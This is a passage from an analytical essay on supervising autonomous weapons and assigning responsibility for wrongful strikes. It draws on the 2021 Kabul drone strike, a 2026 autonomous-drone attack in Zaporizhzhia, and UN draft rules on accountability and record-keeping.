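Planted test cases should also be as rare as real ones. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a particular kind of object. They missed it 7 percent of the time when half the images contained one, and 30 percent of the time when only one in a hundred did. An operator who does well in an exercise with many planted civilians may therefore do much worse on a shift when such cases are rare. Planting an occasional case during ordinary shifts may help, because it gives the operator some reason to expect one.

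The force has to make sure that a planted case can't release a weapon or delay a real decision. Planting cases in live video is harder, because a false pedestrian drawn on the screen could hide a real one. The brigade could instead test the observer on its rehearsal nights, when the drones' warheads are disabled. Soldiers would walk into the freight yard at times the observer doesn't know, while the drones stay at a safe height and only report what they would have attacked. The brigade could then measure how often the observer lets go of the switch, and how quickly.

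When operators do badly on the test pictures, the commander should suspend the autonomous mode before looking for the cause. The cause may be the screen or the pace rather than the operator. If operators expect punishment for every miss, they may learn to spot the test pictures and neglect the real ones.

### Stopping an attack that has begun

An operator can veto an attack only until the weapon can no longer be stopped. For an ordinary artillery shell, that is the moment of firing. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board thought the officer in the F/A-18 case had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls the board's view hindsight and doubts that the crew knew for certain it had engaged an aircraft. The ability to abort helps little unless the operator receives new information after launch.

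Engineers can work backwards from impact to find the last moment at which the operator can still respond to a new event. If the picture takes half a second to arrive, the operator one and a half seconds to react, the command half a second to travel and the weapon two seconds to turn away, the operator cannot respond in time to anything that happens in the last 4.5 seconds. With a munition that takes twelve seconds to reach its target, the operator can therefore respond to events in the first 7.5 seconds of flight. With one that takes four seconds, the operator can supervise the countdown before launch but cannot veto the strike afterwards, so the force should treat the munition as unrecallable when it decides where to use it.

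Operators also need somewhere safe to send a weapon they divert. When civilians appear near a target, American aircrews sometimes steer a laser-guided missile away to a spot chosen beforehand, a manoeuvre they call "shift cold". In a city, an empty spot may be hard to find. If the nearest one is a park 300 metres away and the munition flies at 50 metres a second, it takes six seconds to get there, so the operator has to decide that much earlier. Disarming the warhead in the air reduces the danger, but a falling drone can still kill someone.

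When the radio link fails, the weapon has to follow instructions it already has. For attacks on ground targets in a city, those instructions could be as follows.

| When the link fails | What the weapon does |
|---|---|
| During the search | Begins no attack, climbs to regain the link, and leaves for a recovery point if that doesn't work |
| After it has begun an attack but can still turn away | Turns away to the chosen empty spot |
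| After the last stopping point | Continues, because nothing else is possible |
| When it can't reach the recovery point | Disarms itself and lands in a marked area |

An automatic gun that shoots down rockets should not stop firing whenever it loses contact with headquarters, because a jammer would then open the base to attack. Its crew is usually close by and can switch it off by hand.

Short interruptions in the radio link are harder to deal with than a complete failure. The signal may drop out for a second or two every minute between buildings, and a drone that turns away each time would hardly ever complete an attack. Crews will want the drone to be allowed to continue through longer interruptions. The commander should set the limit based on how many people use the street, since they bear the risk of an attack that nobody is watching. When the link returns, the drone should need a new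 approval, because more people may have entered the street in the meantime.

Weapons can also shut down without a signal. The 1996 version of the mine protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets two requirements for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90 percent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup that relies on a part wearing out, such as a battery running flat, must leave no more than one in a thousand working after 120 days. A loitering drone could have a timer that disarms it at the end of the permitted hours and a fuse that can't fire once the battery is empty, though on a city street the deadlines would have to be minutes instead of months. The warhead would still contain explosive, so the crew should record where each drone came down and send a bomb disposal team before residents find the wreckage.

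## Investigating a wrongful attack and assigning responsibility

Some wrongful attacks will happen despite every limit and every observer, and someone must then establish what happened and who is responsible. This is hard even when people made all the decisions. The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians during the evacuation, shows how far an inquiry can get when no decision was left to a machine.

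### Eight hours and two minutes

Three days before the strike, a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at an airport gate. According to a briefing transcript from U.S. Central Command (2021), American forces then received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats within 36 hours. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly in this intelligence.

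At 8:52 on the morning of the strike, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, and its occupants collected a bag. Drones followed the car for the next eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and spent the day carrying passengers and visiting the organisation's office. In the afternoon, men loaded the boot with items that the team directing the strike took for explosives. At 4:51 Ahmadi backed into a courtyard about 3 kilometres from the airport, the closest he had come to it all day. A Hellfire missile hit the car at 4:53.

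The cell had waited for the car to stop and set the missile to explode inside it, partly to protect bystanders. It had counted two men and believed no civilians were nearby. The missile killed three men and seven children. CIVIC (2021), which works to protect civilians in conflict, lists three of Ahmadi's children and a two-year-old among the dead.

General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed Central Command, said that this was "not a rushed strike" but also spoke of "extreme time pressure". Each description fits part of the day, because the cell followed the car for eight hours but, by McKenzie's timings, had two minutes to study the courtyard where the missile would explode. ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle* puts that last look at up to four or five minutes, which is still only about 1 percent of the cell's time.

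The first official accounts were wrong. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous", and officials took a large fireball as a sign that the car had carried explosives. Investigators later concluded that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused the fireball. Truthout's *Report reveals US lied about Afghan civilians killed in 2021 drone strike*, citing the New York Times, says military analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes and assessed within three hours that at least three children were dead. McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after Times reporters published their own reconstruction of Ahmadi's day.

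### Many errors and no culprit

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike with access to the data, intelligence and communications of the people who conducted it. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that he found no violation of the law of war and no individual conduct that amounted to criminal negligence, but described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* adds that he blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new facts as support for existing beliefs. The review also found evidence of children at the site two minutes before launch, though Said thought this evidence was easy to miss unless someone was looking for it.

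His full report stayed classified. The New York Times had to sue to obtain about 25 minutes of drone video and 66 redacted pages of Central Command's own investigation. Gulf Today's *Pentagon releases first video of botched Kabul airstrike* (2022) describes the video, and JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) covers the redacted pages.

McKenzie had called himself "fully responsible" for the strike. Nightingale's *Pentagon watchdog investigation finds no evidence of misconduct in Afghan airstrike* reports that Said recommended no disciplinary action. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody. The inquiry could establish what people saw, what they believed and when they acted, but their smaller errors did not amount to a case against any one of them.

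### The same car, with nobody choosing it

Suppose the cell had instead launched an autonomous drone that morning. Its target profile is a white Corolla that stops at the suspect compound and is later loaded with heavy containers. The drone is permitted to strike a matching car once the car parks within four kilometres of the airport. At 4:53 it strikes Ahmadi's car, killing the same ten people. An officer approved the profile, but nobody selected Ahmadi's car.

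In the real case, investigators could ask members of the cell why they thought the containers held explosives. If an autonomous drone had made that judgment, the inquiry would depend on records.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, including the whole courtyard and not only the car | Whether the children were visible, and for how long |
| Software version and target profile | Whether the same software selects the same car again |
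| Limits in force at launch, and any later changes | Whether the strike was inside the permitted area and hours, and who had approved them |
| Operator's actions and a recording of the screen | What the operator could see, and whether anyone tried to stop the attack |
| Alerts and match scores, with times | What the software reported, and how long before impact |
| Position and radio link | Whether an order to stop could have reached the drone |
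| Test results and earlier false selections | What the commander knew, or could have known, before launch |

All the clocks have to agree, or investigators will end up with two minutes in one account and five in another.

If these records survive, investigators may learn some things more easily than they did about the human cell. They can run the recorded video through the same software, then remove the containers from the picture and see whether the car still matches. They can't repeat the decision with a strike cell in the same way, because its members already know how the attack ended. But a replay only shows which details the software responded to, not whether somebody should have chosen different ones. It also requires the exact software version and settings, which a routine update may have overwritten.

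The bigger difficulty is that a loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so anything stored only on board is likely to be lost. A Reaper, by contrast, fires a missile and flies home with its recordings. The force can keep copies of the munition's software, profile and limits on the ground, but it has the video only if the radio link carried it. A munition that is searching for targets alone because of jamming sends nothing, so investigators would lose the pictures and scores from the part of the flight that nobody watched.

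It would help investigators if the drone transmitted a small log of its position, mode and match score. Sending 50 bytes ten times a second takes 500 bytes a second, whereas a modest video stream might need 250,000. The drone could send the log in bursts whenever the link briefly returned. Engineers could also fit a memory unit that survives the explosion, though it adds weight and the enemy may find it first. A second drone filming each strike would provide a view that doesn't depend on the weapon's own sensors.

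### What investigators recovered in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* relays a New York Times investigation into the attack. Operators had launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line and had no radio link to them. The software selected the target, most likely the station's propane tanks. But the drone hit a nearby block of flats instead, and its warhead went off close to residents who had taken cover. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

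Investigators found cheap Nvidia computers in two of the drones. The computers were not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that specified what the drones had been trained to attack. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. This is much better evidence than the United Nations panel offered about the Kargu-2 in Libya. It shows what the drones were built to do and makes it very unlikely that a person steered the final attack. It is weaker evidence of what the software selected in the last seconds, so the propane tanks are only the most likely target.

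Unlike Said, these investigators had the wreckage but not the orders. They couldn't interview the launch crew or read what its commander had been told about the software's errors. The Russian side presumably has that information but lacks the drone's computer, so each side in a war may hold only part of the evidence an inquiry needs. Armies also have good reasons to use encryption, which would have left the Ukrainians with even less to examine.

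The comment article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) discusses the strike and an earlier attack near Bakhmut, in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers after AI had identified the targets. The drones' maker, which has a commercial interest in them, provided the account of how they were used. No court seems to have tried anyone for an attack by an autonomous weapon, and no government appears to have published a full inquiry into one.

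### Intent, recklessness and command responsibility

Criminal liability depends on what a person had in mind as well as what happened. Someone intends a death if they mean to cause it and, under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), also if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed.

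The officer who launched the drone over Kabul did not mean to kill Ahmadi's family, but what the officer knew about the profile could still greatly affect the case. Suppose the drone will make three strikes, and tests have shown that nine in ten cars matching the profile belong to civilians. The chance that all three strikes hit attackers is one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). An officer who knew this could hardly deny knowing that civilians would die.

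If the tests had shown that one matching car in ten was civilian, launching might be reckless. The officer would reply that another bomb at the airport could kill a hundred people, and a court would have to take that seriously. An officer who never asked for the error rate might be negligent. An officer who obtained careful tests showing an error rate of one in ten thousand may have committed no crime, even though the same ten people died.

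The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but most lawyers think the ICC's general rule requires more. Negligence usually leads at most to charges under national military law, such as dereliction of duty, or to administrative punishment.

Commanders can also be convicted under command responsibility if their subordinates committed crimes, they knew or should have known about them, and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes. This doctrine fits the changed case poorly because a drone can't commit a crime, so there is no subordinate's crime. It would apply if a captain had recklessly launched the drone with a profile known to be bad, and a colonel who knew about it had let the launch go ahead. Without a guilty captain, prosecutors would have to charge the colonel for the colonel's own decisions.

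Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, given that the operators had selected a category of target rather than a victim. But a petrol station is normally a civilian object. Unless it was serving Ukraine in a way that made it a lawful target, sending drones to blow up its tanks could be a crime whatever the software did next. Prosecutors would then need to prove what the operators knew about the station, as they would after an artillery attack. The software makes responsibility harder to assign if the station was a lawful target and only the route to it was dangerous.

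### Who could answer for the harm

In the Kabul example, there are five candidates.

| Who | What could make them answerable | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Ignoring children who were plainly visible while there was time to stop | There may have been no picture, no link or no time |
| Commander | Launching with a profile known to match civilian cars | Test results may have given good reason for trust |
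| Approving official | Clearing the weapon despite bad results or no urban tests | The approval came long before this attack and may have covered other uses |
| Developer | Hiding a known fault or inventing test results | Secrecy, and American courts that largely shield contractors who build to military specifications |
| State | Breach of the law by its forces | An honest mistake may not be a breach, and victims may have no court to go to |

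"Developer" should mean whoever trained the recognition software or assembled the weapon. A company that makes a general-purpose chip is only remotely connected to the choice of propane tanks as targets. Nvidia told the Times that its computers are designed for civilian robotics and that it doesn't sell them in Russia, though resellers do offer them.

Several of these people may share the fault. A programmer may have tested the weapon on too few streets, an official may have accepted the results, and a commander may have extended the hours it could operate. If each contribution is too small to punish, no one will be punished, as happened after the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021.

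### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that sufficiently autonomous weapons would leave nobody to fairly blame. He assumes that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes. The programmers are not responsible if they warned users that the machine might choose badly, and the more the machine acts on what it has learned, the less its choices are theirs. The commander orders the launch but can't control which target the machine picks. The machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who can act on their own without being fully responsible for what they do.

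Sparrow had in mind machines that form and act on reasons of their own. The Zaporizhzhia drone was much simpler. People had trained it to recognise certain objects and sent it where it would find them. His argument therefore applies less well to today's weapons than its frequent use in the debate suggests.

In 2013, the lawyer Michael Schmitt gave the standard reply that the person who decides to launch the weapon is responsible for that decision. On this view, a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do is at fault for using it. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 supports this by prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack can't be anticipated and limited as IHL requires.

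This answers a good part of Sparrow's case. Commanders can be responsible without foreseeing which car the drone will hit, as long as they could foresee that it would hit civilian cars at some rate. The reply works much less well when testers and officials have assured the commander that the weapon is safe, and it then fails in a way that no test revealed. Punishing the commander would give the victims' relatives someone to blame, but it would be hard to say what the commander should have done differently, and if the commander did nothing wrong, the reply can't close the responsibility gap.

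Castellanos-Jankiewicz also thinks that when jamming cuts the link, only decisions made before launch can matter for liability, and that prosecution would be unlikely if the drone killed unforeseeably while nobody could observe it. He is probably right about prosecution, but his claim that nobody can verify what such a drone targeted is too strong. The launch order still exists, the profile and test results may too, and investigators in Zaporizhzhia worked out a good deal from a computer without a link.

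The other main reply is that a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces regardless of individual guilt. If those acts break IHL, the state may owe compensation. Nobody has to prove what a particular officer was thinking, so state responsibility works better than criminal law when many people each made a small error.

It still requires a breach, however, and Said found none in Kabul. McKenzie said officials were considering ex gratia payments, which are made without admitting legal liability, and the Pentagon later offered them. Foreign victims of combat can rarely sue the American government in its own courts, and no international court automatically hears their claims. Compensation may also change nothing for the people who wrote the profile.

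The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even without fault, much as companies must pay for accidents in some dangerous industries. Her proposal would have covered the family in the changed Kabul case. It might give governments a financial reason to test these weapons more thoroughly, although a rich state could treat the payments as a running cost. States that resist binding rules on autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept this liability voluntarily.

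### Blaming a person who had no time

Suppose the drone over Kabul had used the ten-second countdown from the shopping street, which leaves nine seconds for review, and an operator had failed to cancel the attack. The inquiry could truthfully report that a human had supervised it and missed the children. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because, like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over.

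A whole strike cell missed the children in two minutes, so one person would have very little chance of spotting them in nine seconds. Before blaming the operator, an inquiry should use the logs to work out how long the operator could see the evidence while the attack could still be stopped, then compare that with the time trained operators needed in trials. If most of them couldn't find a half-hidden child in nine seconds, the fault lies with whoever chose the countdown or approved the weapon with it. If the force never ran such trials, it has no basis for saying the operator should have done better.

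An operator who had a minute and a clear picture, but spent that minute on the telephone, should be held responsible because the job was possible. Automation bias is harder to judge, because a force that trains people to trust the software is partly responsible when they do. The British inquiry into the 2003 Tornado shootdown also examined causes beyond the Patriot crew's actions.

### What the United Nations text asks for

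Under the December 2025 draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States "must" ensure individual accountability, including by keeping these weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They must also have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of IHL. The draft uses the weaker "should" for clear interfaces, guidance and training.

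A state would have to investigate the changed Kabul strike, since nobody could rule out a violation before investigating. It might not have to investigate a drone that mistakenly dived at an empty civilian car and missed. A force still has good reason to investigate such near misses, because doing so could reveal a fault before it kills someone.

The draft doesn't list the records that states must keep. The July 2026 version came closer by requiring traceability and explainability. According to the United Nations' machine transcript of a session, Britain's delegate said that traceability generally means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than tracing a weapon to an accountable person. She thought "explainability" alone would be clearer. Mexico wanted to keep both terms as a basis for accountability. Human Rights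 Watch noted that the adopted report contains neither. A government could argue that it has an effective investigation mechanism even if its drones record nothing, although it is hard to see how investigators could be effective without evidence.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticizes the adopted text for assigning no responsibility to the companies that build these systems, and he wants them to be liable. In a separate United Nations transcript, Turkey said that nothing in the report should be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. Withholding these is understandable between rival armies, but if a company used Turkey's reading to withhold them from its own government's investigators, the investigators couldn't replay an attack.

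States also disagreed about who should investigate. Mozambique wanted each state to decide how to set up its internal mechanism, while Peru was willing to drop the word "internal". Ukraine argued that the duties to suppress and investigate violations are already customary law and don't fall exclusively within a state's jurisdiction. If the inquiry into the strike on Zaporizhzhia were purely internal, Russian officials would be investigating a Russian launch while the drone's computer was in Ukraine.
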